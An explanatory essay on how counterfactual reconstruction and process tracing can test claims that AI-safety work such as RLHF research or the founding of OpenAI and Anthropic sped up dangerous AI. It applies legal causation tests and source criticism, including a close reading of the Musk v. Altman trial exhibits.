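# Judging whether a past AI strategy decision caused harm: counterfactual reconstruction and process tracing

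## What it means to say that a decision caused harm

Counterfactual reconstruction and process tracing are methods for finding out whether a past decision caused a particular outcome. In counterfactual reconstruction, the investigator works out what would probably have happened if the decision had been different. In process tracing, the investigator checks each step that should link the decision to the outcome against documents, dates and testimony. Historians, lawyers and political scientists use both. The methods matter for artificial intelligence because critics now accuse people who set out to make AI safer of having made it more dangerous. An action backfires when people take it to reduce a risk and the risk ends up higher than if they had not taken it.

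The best-known accusation of this kind is against people who feared advanced AI but helped to found, fund and staff the companies now racing to build it. Dario Amodei, for example, worked on safety at OpenAI and also co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that led to ChatGPT. In 2021 he and colleagues who had fallen out with OpenAI's leadership set up Anthropic as a more careful competitor, and it now sells some of the most capable models in the world. Critics within the safety community argue that these people removed most of the obstacles to a product like ChatGPT and so took away years the world could have used to prepare. Defenders reply that another company would have scaled up language models soon enough.

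Nobody can rerun the years from 2017 to 2022 to see who is right, and there are too few cases for statistics. Only a handful of leading laboratories had founders with safety motives, and the later ones were partly reactions to the earlier ones. There were also many other causes. Google researchers published the Transformer, the network design used in every GPT model, in 2017; Nvidia supplied the chips; Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019. And the harm that critics fear most, a catastrophe from AI that people cannot control, has not happened and may never happen. The charge therefore has to be that someone raised a risk or brought a date forward. Courts have faced a similar difficulty, although in their cases the harm has already occurred. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, judges who cannot establish that a victim would have escaped harm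 without the defendant's act sometimes settle for the weaker finding that the victim's risk would have been lower.

The same few decisions come up again and again in the argument over AI.

| Date | Decision | What critics say it did |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London to build general-purpose AI | Made the goal respectable and drew in Google, which bought the company in 2014 |
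| December 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announce OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that promises to develop AI for everyone's benefit | Gave DeepMind a serious rival |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned with catastrophic risks, awards OpenAI $30 million over three years | Lent money and credibility to a future front-runner |
| 2017–2020 | Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind develop RLHF, first on simulated robots and Atari games; OpenAI then applies it to language models | Made language models fit to sell |
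| 2021 | Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic | Added another competitor at the frontier |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Set off the commercial race |
| 17 November 2023 | OpenAI's board removes Altman as chief executive; he returns within a week | Cost safety-minded directors their seats and left Altman stronger |

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model learns to score well on those predictions. RLHF's inventors wanted to give AI systems goals too complicated to write as a formula, and OpenAI later used it to turn text predictors into assistants that follow instructions.

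### The but-for test and where it misleads

Lawyers usually begin with the but-for test, under which an action is a cause of an outcome if, without the action, the outcome would not have happened or would not have happened when it did. The test is attractive because anyone judging a decision wants to know whether it made a difference.

The test is hard to apply because it requires judging what would have happened without the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a defendant who destroys the life preserver on a tug. A crewman later falls overboard and drowns. It is uncertain whether anyone would have thought to throw the preserver, or thrown it far enough. It is also unclear what should replace the defendant's act in the counterfactual, because heavy seas might have destroyed the preserver instead. The same problem arises in asking what would have happened but for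 the founding of OpenAI. Its first researchers might have stayed at Google, gone back to universities or started much the same company under another name, and each alternative gives a different answer.

The test also counts too many things as causes. If a railway worker culpably delays a train and a flood hits it much further down the line, the delay passes the test, though hardly anyone would say it caused the damage. The test would likewise count the video gamers who bought Nvidia's early graphics chips as a cause of ChatGPT.

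Even with complete knowledge of the facts, the but-for test gives the wrong answer in two situations. One is overdetermination, in which each of several causes is enough by itself to produce the outcome. The usual legal example is two fires that merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Suppose that laboratories A and B release equally convincing chatbots in the same week, and that either release alone would have started a spending race among all large technology companies. Because the race would have started without either one of the releases, neither passes the test, and so neither seems to have caused the race.

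The other is pre-emption, in which one cause produces the outcome and a backup would have produced it otherwise. Suppose Laboratory A releases its chatbot in November and the race begins, but Laboratory B would have released almost the same product in March. If the outcome is simply "a race", both releases fail the but-for test, because either would have been enough without the other. Yet A's release started the race, just as the first fire to reach a house burns it down even if a second fire arrives later. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, insist that both kinds of case are not rare in the courts. They may well be the normal case in AI, where several well-funded groups often chase the same result.

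The easiest fix is to include the date in the outcome. Courts have sometimes stated this as a rule that a cause must accelerate its effect. Laboratory A then counts as a cause of the race starting in November rather than the following March, and its contribution is a four-month acceleration.

Wright and Puppe reject this repair. They think it assumes its conclusion, because a detailed enough description of an injury can make anything a cause of it, even the victim's hat. They add that a pre-empting cause need not act faster than the cause it pre-empts. For example, one enemy poisons a desert traveller's water, and another, who doesn't know about the poison, empties the canteen. The traveller dies of thirst. The second enemy killed him, even if he died later than he would have from the poison.

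These are good objections in tort law, where the legal injury is normally the burnt house or the death, regardless of when it happened. They are weaker against claims about AI timelines. Someone who accuses a laboratory of speeding AI up is complaining about the date, so the description of the outcome should include it. They are still good objections to the looser charge that a laboratory "started the race". Including the date also does not help at all when two releases come at the same moment.

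### A necessary element of a sufficient set

Richard Wright's *Causation in Tort Law* (1985) provides the standard legal fix. It builds on a definition that the legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré published in 1959. Wright named the test NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that together suffice for the outcome, and if the set would no longer suffice without it. The set itself need not be necessary, because other sets may also suffice for the outcome.

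To apply this test to the simultaneous releases, we can list what a race needs: powerful chips, investors with money, rival companies able to copy the product, an industry that is not yet racing, and one convincing chatbot. If the list includes A's chatbot but not B's, the conditions are sufficient for a race. Without A's chatbot, the remaining conditions are not sufficient, so A's release is a cause. By the same reasoning, B's release is also a cause.

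In the pre-emption case the results differ. A's set was complete in November. B's set was never complete because it required an industry that was not yet racing, and by March the industry already was, just as the second fire has no house left to burn. A is therefore a cause and B is not, even if B was certain to succeed. Wright and Puppe similarly argue that a lethal dose of poison with no antidote does not cause the victim's death if she is beheaded with an axe before the poison takes effect.

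The test also covers contributions that are neither necessary nor sufficient alone. If a motion needs two votes and gets three, each of the three voters is a cause, because that voter and either of the others make up the two votes needed. A field of many laboratories may be more like this vote than like the two fires. Perhaps three companies succeeded with language models, and any two of those successes would have been enough to persuade rival boards to commit their money.

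Wright and Puppe disagree beyond that point in their joint article. Suppose that a decision needs 2N votes, that one person casts 2N and that another casts N. Wright counts the smaller voter as a cause, because one can describe the larger contribution as "at least N", which leaves the smaller one to complete the required 2N. Puppe does not, because the larger voter meets the whole requirement alone. The theory therefore has no agreed answer on whether a small donor to a laboratory counts as a cause when its other backers could cover the full bill.

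Richard Fumerton and Ken Kress, in *Causation and the Law*, found both "necessary" and "sufficient" ambiguous in Wright's definition. The ambiguity matters in cases of pre-emption, because an investigator can't rule out B without knowing that B's process stopped short of the outcome, which is a good part of what the investigator is trying to find out.

Philosophers and computer scientists study the same problem under the name actual causation, which concerns whether one particular event caused another, as opposed to general claims such as "smoking causes cancer". Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl represented such cases with variables and equations. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) simplified their definition to a but-for test repeated with chosen facts held at their actual values. If we hold fixed that B's chatbot set off no race and remove A's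 chatbot, the race disappears, so A's release was a cause. If the releases were simultaneous, the pair is the cause and each release is part of it. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists later definitions, which build NESS-style sets into the same formalism.

Halpern (2014) notes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that a verdict holds only relative to a model, and that two closely related models of the same event can give opposite verdicts. To tell a pre-empting cause from its backup, an investigator's model must include some fact that would have been different if the backup had produced the outcome. If two gunmen fire from opposite sides, the side on which the bullet entered is such a fact. In the AI case, one candidate is when Google reacted. Its leaders declared a "code red" after ChatGPT's release, but had made no comparable change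 of course when OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 in 2020.

### Four questions that people run together

Much of the argument over backfires is confused because "caused harm" can mean several things. People may be asking whether the action contributed to the outcome, how much it contributed, whether its net effect was bad, or whether the people who took it were to blame, given what they knew. A person can consistently answer yes to one of these questions and no to another.

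Contribution is the easiest to establish. Under the NESS test, the researchers who invented the Transformer, Nvidia's engineers, Microsoft's executives and OpenAI's safety researchers probably all contributed to ChatGPT, so saying that any of them "contributed" conveys little. The common defence that somebody else would have done it anyway does not refute a claim of contribution. Wright and Puppe treat that argument as a limit on legal responsibility, separate from causation. It can spare a defendant who left the victim no worse off than he would otherwise have been. A laboratory that uses the defence in effect admits that it contributed and denies that it made a difference.

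The law has another such limit, for later human choices. Halpern gives the example of Anne, who carelessly spills petrol. If Bob carelessly drops a cigarette in it, Anne is still legally a cause of the fire, but not if he throws the cigarette in maliciously. This rule, which is about legal liability, might also excuse researchers who publish a method that other companies then choose to exploit. But for someone deciding whether to publish a method, the foreseeable choices of other people are part of the consequences.

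How much an action contributed to an outcome is a matter of degree, and Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* proposes a way to measure it. An action's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before changing the action alone would change the outcome. In an election won 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so N is 0 and each of those voters has degree 1. In an election won 11–0, five other votes must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6. If two laboratories made simultaneous releases, either of which would have started the race, each has degree 1/2. With three such laboratories, each has degree 1/3.

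The degrees of the six winning voters in the 6–5 election add up to 6, so these numbers are not shares of the damage. The measure has a larger limitation in cases of pre-emption. There, one can hold fixed the fact that the backup did nothing, and no other change is needed, so the laboratory that came first gets the full degree of 1 whether its rival was a week or ten years behind. For someone who cares about how much time the world had to prepare, that difference is nearly all that matters, and months of speed-up are a better unit.

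The net effect of a decision is the difference between the whole history that followed it and the one that would have followed otherwise, counting benefits as well as harms. RLHF may have led to ChatGPT being released earlier and also made chatbots less likely to help with dangerous requests. Anthropic may have intensified competition while producing safety research that nobody else would have done. The balance can also change depending on when one assesses it.

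A critic also cannot find the net effect by following a chain of causes link by link. Halpern describes a sick man, Billy, who will be cured by one dose of medicine but killed by two. Monday's doctor treats him, so Tuesday's doctor does not. Because he gets no second dose, Billy is alive on Wednesday. Both links are sound, but Monday's treatment does not cause Billy to be alive on Wednesday, because without it Tuesday's doctor would give him the single dose and he would live anyway. Similarly, even if RLHF brought about ChatGPT, and ChatGPT brought about the race, the race might still have happened without RLHF, so a critic has to check what other actors would have done without it.

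Blame depends on what people knew, or should have known, when they decided. Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility they should have expected, averaged over the possibilities open at the time. A doctor who prescribes a drug that kills a patient may be fully responsible for the death but not to blame, if nobody could have known that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. A similar argument can be made about the publication of the first RLHF results in June 2017, when the first GPT model was still a year away and the experiments involved teaching a simulated robot to do backflips.

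Ignorance does not always excuse a decision. Halpern also imagines a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which. When the prisoner dies, that marksman has degree of responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0, but all ten have the same degree of blame, 1/10, because each fired knowing the odds. Founders of a laboratory who expected a race and joined it hoping to win it safely look more like the marksmen than the doctor. To judge their blame fairly, we need to know what odds of harm they gave at the time, and their later recollections are a poor guide to that.

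## Stating the accusation as a testable claim

The claim that RLHF research backfired is too vague for any document or date to refute. A critic might use "RLHF research" to mean the first experiments of 2017, everything that safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind did with the method up to 2020, or the later work that turned it into a product. The harm might be an earlier ChatGPT, fiercer competition or a greater chance that people lose control of AI. When evidence counts against one meaning, the critic can switch to another without noticing.

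Softening the accusation to say that RLHF research "mattered" doesn't help. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) argue in *Understanding Bayesianism* that "X matters" is too vague to test, because it doesn't specify how large a part X played, by what process, or whether X worked alone or with other causes. To test a hypothesis, an investigator has to be able to picture a world where it is true in enough detail to judge how likely each piece of evidence would be in that world.

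The claim should state from the start how much the decision allegedly contributed to the harm. TASO's *Process Tracing*, a briefing from a British centre that evaluates higher-education programmes, describes a study by Delahais and Lacouette-Fougère of eight French government policy reviews. The researchers asked whether each review's contribution to later reforms was possible, whether it was probable, and how intense it was. They included intensity to avoid overstating contributions that were real but marginal.

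### Action, contrast, outcome and date

The action has to be one that people meant to reduce a risk. The research that safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind did between June 2017, when the first RLHF results came out, and September 2020, when OpenAI published its results on training language models to summarise text, best fits this description. The product engineering of 2021 and 2022 also had commercial aims, so it is better to treat it as a possible effect of the research.

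The critic then has to choose a contrast, the situation to compare with what happened. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, uses the term "contrast space" for the alternatives that define what it means for something to be absent. RLHF research could have been absent in several ways, which lead to different accusations.

If none of this research had been done, OpenAI would have needed another way to make its models follow instructions, unless someone else had invented RLHF. This is the right comparison for a funder who wants to know whether the work was worth supporting.

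If the same research had come two years later, ChatGPT might have been delayed by much less than two years. More than five years passed between the first RLHF results and ChatGPT, and GPT-3 did not exist for the first three. OpenAI could have begun in 2019 and perhaps still had the method ready by the time its language models were good enough to use it.

If the researchers had done the work but not published it, ChatGPT would probably have appeared at about the same time, since OpenAI's staff would still have known the method, as would the former colleagues who founded Anthropic. Withholding publication would have changed how quickly other companies could copy the product. Someone who objects to publication is therefore objecting to the rivalry after ChatGPT, and evidence about how OpenAI built ChatGPT is barely relevant to that objection.

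The outcome needs a unit. "Closer" should become a number of months, and "more dangerous" a change in the probability of catastrophe. The claim also needs a threshold, because otherwise a speed-up of one day would prove the critic right. For the arrival of a popular chatbot, a speed-up of six months is a reasonable threshold. Finally, the critic has to say when to judge the outcome, since an action that looks harmful after three years may look beneficial after ten.

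### Five links and their combined probability

The accusation is really a chain of claims:

1. The research led to a usable chatbot earlier.
2. The chatbot brought in more investment and rivalry, sooner.
3. Investment and rivalry brought dangerous AI systems forward.
4. The earlier arrival of those systems left less time for safety work.
5. The lost time raised the risk of catastrophe by more than RLHF lowered it in other ways.

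Each link in the causal chain should compare the real history with the same alternative history. Otherwise the conclusion can be false even though every step is true, as in the case of Billy and his two doctors. The investment link should therefore claim that companies spent more by 2024 than they would have if the research had never happened, not just that ChatGPT made them spend.

A chain is less likely to be true than any of its links. If each of the five links has an 80% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. So a person can find every step convincing and still have good reason to think the whole story is probably false. Each link would need a probability above about 87% for the chain to be more likely true than not, and nearly 96% for the chain to reach 80%.

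Independence is a strong assumption here. Each link should be given its probability assuming the earlier links hold, which may be higher than its probability taken alone. If investors were so impressed by ChatGPT that they spent heavily on rivals, they probably also paid for the larger models that led to dangerous systems sooner. If the first link has a probability of 80%, and each of the other four has a probability of 95% given the earlier ones, the probability of the whole chain is 65%. Dependence can also make a link less likely. A race intense enough to produce dangerous systems sooner may also draw money, researchers and governments into safety work, which lowers the probability of the fourth link. If we know only that each link taken alone has a probability of 80%, the probability of the whole chain could be anything from zero to 80%.

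The result is only the probability of harm by this one route. RLHF might have raised the risk in another way, for example by teaching models to sound trustworthy when they are not, and that would need its own chain. The probability also doesn't measure the size of the harm. A year gained at the chatbot stage may shrink to a few weeks by the time dangerous systems arrive, so the speed-up in months needs a separate estimate.

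A single link is hard to test when there is only one case. Wang (2026), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, offers a partial solution by treating detailed features of an outcome as observable consequences of the supposed cause, given suitable background assumptions. ChatGPT's early answers were polite and rather long, with many caveats and refusals. One might expect these features if human raters had rewarded them, so they are some evidence that RLHF shaped the product. But the first link depends on the claim that the public would have ignored a chatbot without RLHF, and the features are much weaker evidence for that.

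### Ricks and Liu's checklist

Ricks and Liu (2018), in *Process-Tracing Research Designs*, set out seven steps for testing a causal explanation of a single case. Investigators complete the first five before collecting any evidence, so that they know what they expect to find. They can revise those steps when new evidence comes in.

The first step is to identify hypotheses, including at least one rival. Here the main hypothesis is the five-link chain, and the obvious rivals are that better chips or larger base models caused the race. (A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, before anyone fine-tunes it into an assistant.) TASO adds that the investigator should specify what to expect if each hypothesis is true and if it is false.

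The next step is a timeline, which should run from the first appearance of the supposed cause to the outcome or shortly after it. For the first two links, it would run roughly as follows. Researchers published both RLHF and the Transformer in June 2017. OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-2 in 2019, opened access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and made models trained with RLHF the default for its paying customers in January 2022. It released ChatGPT that November, and Microsoft announced a much larger investment in OpenAI in January 2023. A timeline shows whether causes came before their effects, and it can also reveal a cause the investigator missed. Here, GPT-3 came about halfway between the first RLHF results and ChatGPT, so the list of rival causes must include base models.

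The third step is a causal graph, a diagram of the moments when a choice or an outside event could have changed the result. Ricks and Liu draw the causal process in solid lines and use dashed lines for events that are interesting but may not belong to it. OpenAI's decisions to try RLHF on language models and to put a free chatbot on the web would have solid lines. The popularity of AI image generators in the summer of 2022 would have a dashed line, because it excited investors but did not depend on RLHF.

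The fourth and fifth steps are to name a realistic alternative at each of those moments and to work out what would have followed from it. There must be a reason to think the alternative could have happened. For November 2022, a good reason is that OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 that August and could have waited to launch a chatbot with it. The public excitement would then probably have begun around March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. In 2019, the safety team could have kept RLHF to games and simulated robots. OpenAI might then have relied on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers written by people. Ricks and Liu hold that if no other outcome was plausible at some moment, no real choice took place then. They also insist that counterfactuals are not evidence in themselves. Imagining the March launch only helps an investigator decide what to look for,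 such as records of whether OpenAI's managers considered waiting.

The last two steps are to plan the search for evidence, first for the main hypothesis and then for each rival. Most of what an investigator finds will only weakly support the main hypothesis, so the plan should focus on evidence that could distinguish it from its rivals. The four standard tests of process tracing help identify such evidence. For the chatbot link, an investigator would want records of how test users rated large models with and without RLHF. For its rivals, they would want to know whether cheaper chips or a larger model determined the launch date.

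The order of these last steps may lead an investigator to examine one hypothesis at length and bring in others only to explain what doesn't fit. TASO, following the political scientists Andrew Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel, warns against this. Critics of RLHF can easily make this mistake by starting from the research and mentioning chips at the end, and their opponents can make it by starting from the belief that chatbots were inevitable. Anyone who rewords a hypothesis to save it from contrary evidence should also test new predictions from the reworded version, and this matters more the larger the change.

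### Rivals that can be true together

Proof that chips mattered would not by itself clear the safety researchers, since both could have contributed, but people arguing over RLHF often reason as if it would. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, objects that the existing guidance on process tracing covers only rival explanations that exclude each other, and that such rivals are exceedingly rare in social science. She reanalyzed a well-known study of the Fashoda crisis, an 1898 confrontation between Britain and France on the Upper Nile, and found that the same evidence could lead to new and sometimes contradictory conclusions once she took account of how the explanations were related.

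According to *Teaching Process Tracing* (Collier 2011), two explanations are exclusive if accepting one means rejecting the other. For example, one person believes that OpenAI could not have launched a popular chatbot in 2022 without RLHF, while another believes that supervised fine-tuning would have done just as well by the same date. They can't both be right, so evidence for either view counts against the other.

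Coincident explanations work independently of each other. Better chips made it cheaper to train large models and would have led to dangerous systems sooner even if nobody had built a chatbot. RLHF could have sped this up further by attracting investment, so proof that chips mattered is not evidence against the RLHF claim. The two effects are harder to separate after 2022, because the demand that ChatGPT created also paid for new chips.

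Explanations are congruent when the causes they name interact to produce the outcome. Larger base models and RLHF probably interacted in this way to produce ChatGPT. RLHF could not have made the small GPT model of 2018 knowledgeable, and GPT-3 without further training often continued a question with more questions instead of answering it. If both were needed, it makes little sense to ask which of them was the real cause.

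Zaks's remaining type is the inclusive explanation, an "extension of an existing theory" (quoted in Bennett and colleagues). An extended version of the RLHF claim would be that OpenAI's safety-minded staff brought ChatGPT forward through both RLHF and their work on scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3. Evidence about RLHF supports the narrow and extended claims equally, so only evidence about the scaling work can show whether the extension is justified.

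Bennett and colleagues think the difficulty comes mostly from careless wording and that investigators can always rewrite overlapping explanations as exclusive ones. Their example is the debate over whether greed or grievance causes rebellions. Greed may be the main motive, or grievance may be, or each may independently add to the chance of rebellion, or greedy leaders may succeed only where their followers have grievances. These hypotheses involve the same two causes, but at most one of them can be true.

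We can do the same for the chatbot link by asking whether the large models of 2022 would have made a popular chatbot without RLHF, and whether GPT-3, a 2020 model, would have made one with RLHF.

| 2022 model without RLHF | GPT-3 with RLHF | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Enough | Not enough | Scale was decisive, and the research made little difference to the date |
| Not enough | Enough | RLHF was the bottleneck from 2020, so a delay to the research could have delayed the chatbot by as much |
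| Not enough | Not enough | Both were needed, and a short delay to the research might have cost nothing |
| Enough | Enough | Either would do, which is a case of overdetermination |

The critic's first link holds only if one of the two middle rows is true. The table is a better basis for testing than a list of overlapping causes because each row leads us to expect different evidence. ChatGPT's use of RLHF does little to separate the rows, since we would expect it under all four. Zaks's types still help identify which pairs of explanations need rewriting. Neither approach guarantees a complete list, and this table omits the possibility that the free, simple web page mattered more than either the model or its training.

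### A form for the claim

The form below brings these choices together. The thresholds are for the critic to choose, but before looking at the evidence.

| Question | Answer for the RLHF claim |
|---|---|
| Who did what, and when? | Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed and published RLHF, June 2017 to September 2020 |
| What risk did they mean to reduce? | That AI systems would pursue goals people did not intend |
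| What is the contrast? | The same people work on other safety problems in those years; everyone else remains free to invent RLHF |
| What are the outcomes and units? | Arrival of a chatbot as popular as ChatGPT, in months; arrival of the first AI system able to carry out a major cyberattack unaided, in months; risk of an AI catastrophe, in percentage points |
| What is the date of judgment? | October 2026, counting effects on risk over the following decades |
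| What is the claim in one sentence? | Without this research the chatbot would have come at least six months later and the dangerous system at least three months later, and the risk of catastrophe would be lower |
| What would count against "research led to an earlier chatbot"? | Test users liked large models with only supervised fine-tuning about as much, or another group was within six months of inventing RLHF |
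| Against "the chatbot increased investment and rivalry"? | Companies had already approved similar spending before November 2022 |
| Against "rivalry brought dangerous systems forward"? | Shortages of chips or electricity set the pace whatever companies were willing to spend |
| Against "less time for safety work"? | The most useful safety work needed the stronger models and could not have started earlier |
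| Against "higher risk overall"? | RLHF prevented more harm than the lost time caused; no record can settle this yet, so the critic must give a probability and reasons |
| Which rival excludes the claim? | Supervised fine-tuning would have produced an equally popular chatbot by the same date |
| Which rivals could be true alongside it? | Better chips (coincident); larger base models (congruent); safety staff's work on scaling (inclusive) |
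| Where could events have gone differently? | OpenAI's use of RLHF on language models in 2019; the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 |
| When should the critic withdraw the claim? | If the evidence puts the chatbot's speed-up below six months, the dangerous system's below three, or the net effect on risk at zero or less |

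## Weighing testimony, memoirs and court records

Judging whether a past decision caused harm requires records, and most records on AI laboratories come from people with a stake in the judgment. Founders tend to remember themselves as careful, their rivals remember them differently, and company lawyers help decide which emails become public. Historians handle such material through source criticism, a procedure for deciding how far and on which points to trust a document or witness.

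Researchers weighing a source ask who made it, when, for whom and with what interest. They also ask how the author learned what he or she reports, and whether other sources that agree got their information independently.

A single document can contain sources written at different times for different readers. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) is a web page published in January, about three months before a trial in which Elon Musk, one of the company's founders, accused two of the others of betraying its charitable purpose. OpenAI wrote the page for the public, to rebut Musk, with billions of dollars at stake. But the page also reproduces notes that Greg Brockman, another founder, made for himself in November 2017, before there was any lawsuit. The commentary is evidence of what OpenAI wanted people to believe in 2026, while the notes are much better evidence of what Brockman was thinking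 in 2017, provided that OpenAI copied them faithfully and left out nothing important.

### Ranking the records

If the question is what people knew and intended, the kinds of record below run roughly from most to least trustworthy.

| Kind of record | Good evidence of | Poor evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and diaries from the time | What the writer knew, wanted and planned on that date | What other people thought; whether anyone carried out the plan |
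| Sworn testimony | Events that the witness saw and that opposing lawyers could check against documents | The witness's own motives years earlier |
| Journalists' books | The order of events; quarrels that the participants never wrote down | Anything that rests on one unnamed person |
| Interviews | How the speaker explains the decision now | Exact dates and wording |
| Memoirs | Friendships, atmosphere, reasons that nobody recorded | The author's own mistakes |
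| Arguments in court filings | What one side claims, and which documents exist | Anything that would hurt that side |

Messages and diaries come first because the people writing them did not yet know how things would turn out. The French historian Marc Bloch especially valued evidence that people left behind without meaning to inform anyone later. Brockman, for example, wrote in his notes that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". The remark matters a good deal when asking whether early donations sped OpenAI up, though it has little to do with whether anyone betrayed a charity. But it comes shortly after the words "statement must be", so Brockman may have been drafting what to tell Musk, and people don't always write what they believe when drafting a message to a difficult donor.

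Sworn testimony has two advantages over an interview. The witness risks prosecution for lying, and a hostile lawyer can ask questions. Neither helps much when a witness describes a feeling from nine years ago or says they can't recall a conversation, because it is very hard to prove that such an answer is a lie.

Emails attached to a court filing as exhibits belong in the top row of the table, and the lawyers' arguments about them belong in the bottom row.

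The ranking of sources also depends on the question. If OpenAI's directors talked by telephone about firing Sam Altman, their testimony may be the only evidence of what they said. For the claim that RLHF made ChatGPT possible, a spreadsheet of test users' ratings from 2022 would be better evidence than any founder's diary.

### The exhibits in Musk v. Altman

The trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, made an unusual amount of this material public. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and left in 2018. In 2023 he started a competitor, xAI, and in 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, alleging that they had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by building a profit-making company on top of the non-profit. He also sued Microsoft, accusing it of helping them. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and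 Delouya, 2026) describes evidence that included hundreds of pages of private emails, text messages, internal meeting notes and Brockman's diaries.

The trial exhibits cover several decisions that matter to the charge that OpenAI brought dangerous AI closer, though nobody at the trial had to prove that charge. The exhibits contain evidence about how far the founders were reacting to Google, how much money they thought they needed, and what Musk might have done without the other founders.

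The best-known exhibit is Brockman's journal entry of 6 November 2017. By then the founders had spent months discussing what they called a "b-corp", a for-profit company with a legal duty to serve a public purpose as well as its shareholders. According to OpenAI, the talks broke down in September because Musk wanted full control. In October Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between, told Brockman and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever that Musk wanted them to commit to the non-profit on his terms. He asked for two more board seats and a promise that they would not quit for some time. Brockman was working out his answer in the journal entry.

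Musk's lawyers quoted fragments of the notes in a court filing, and OpenAI responded by publishing longer passages.

| What Musk's lawyers quoted | What stands around it in the notes |
|---|---|
| In September 2017 Musk wanted OpenAI to stay "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor" | Musk was asking how to turn the non-profit into a company of that description |
| On 6 November Brockman and Sutskever concluded that "we truly want the [for-profit] b-corp" | Sutskever had just said that he could be happy in the non-profit; Brockman also wrote that they preferred the non-profit to joining Tesla |
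| Brockman thought that professing commitment to the non-profit would be "a lie" | It would be a lie if they switched to a b-corp three months later; he then drafted a more guarded statement |

The first row damages Musk's case the most. His lawyers used the phrase to suggest that he had insisted on charity, when he had been discussing how to set up a business. But he added that the non-profit should continue "in some form", so the notes don't show him agreeing to abandon it.

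The longer passages are less helpful to Brockman than OpenAI's commentary suggests. They include the line "the true answer is that we want him out", which was missing from the fragments OpenAI attributed to the filing. Brockman also predicted that Musk would be able to say, correctly, that they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit company, "just without him". He thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the non-profit without Musk. OpenAI says these lines came from people who feared that accepting Musk's terms would be deceptive and therefore never accepted them. The words fit that reading, but they also fit the reading that Brockman knew he was already misleading Musk.

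OpenAI also made a selection. It marked a gap in the middle of the entry, and its commentary quotes sentences from the journal that do not appear in the passages it printed. Comparing the shorter and longer extracts, which were chosen by opposing sides, is better than reading either alone, but it doesn't show the reader the whole journal.

Even a judge's summary can leave out an important condition. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to throw the case out before trial. *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits, reproduces part of her order. She wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest" that Brockman intended to deceive, because he could not claim to be committed to the non-profit when that would be "a lie". She left out the condition about the next three months,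 so someone who knew the entry only from the order would think that Brockman had confessed to more than he did.

An investigator can be fairly confident from the diary entry that Brockman and Sutskever preferred a for-profit company in November 2017, and that Brockman saw the danger of promising otherwise. But a private diary is weak evidence of what its author said to other people, so the entry doesn't establish whether he went on to make that promise.

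### Testimony against documents

Altman and OpenAI said at the trial that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a non-profit forever, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). But in the January order the judge pointed to assurances from late 2017 and early 2018. Altman had said he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit structure and had recommitted to it in a conversation with Zilis, and Brockman had given similar assurances. Atkins (2026) reports in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* that days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit, Brockman asked himself in his journal what would take him to a billion dollars.

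These accounts conflict less than they appear to. In its January post, OpenAI denies that anyone told Musk they had accepted his terms, including the board seats. That could be true even if Altman and Brockman had also told Zilis how much they liked the non-profit. A person can also sincerely support a structure in December without promising to keep it for good. But given the documents, Musk very likely had some reason to think the founders were committed to the non-profit.

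Musk's testimony also conflicts with the documents. He told the court that he had been "a fool" who gave the others free funding to create a startup. Yet in an email of 20 November 2015, which OpenAI has published, he wrote that a standard company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better. The 2017 call notes conflict with his testimony too. When the judge declined in 2025 to stop OpenAI's restructuring before trial, she mentioned evidence that Musk had considered converting it to a for-profit company himself, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. None of this proves that he consented to the eventual structure, since he might have accepted a company that he controlled and still felt cheated when the others built one outside his control. But it is strong evidence against the simpler account that he only ever wanted to fund a charity.

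Some testimony deserves extra weight because it hurt the person giving it. Musk said he began to lose confidence in Altman and Brockman during the 2017 negotiations, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI's main defence was that he had known about the problem for years and sued too late, so he had a strong reason to date his suspicions later.

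Altman testified that when the founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI after his death, Musk said that perhaps he should pass it to his children. OpenAI had told much the same story in its January post, but that does almost nothing to corroborate his testimony, because Altman runs the company. A message from 2017 in which one of the founders mentioned the remark to an outsider would be much stronger corroboration.

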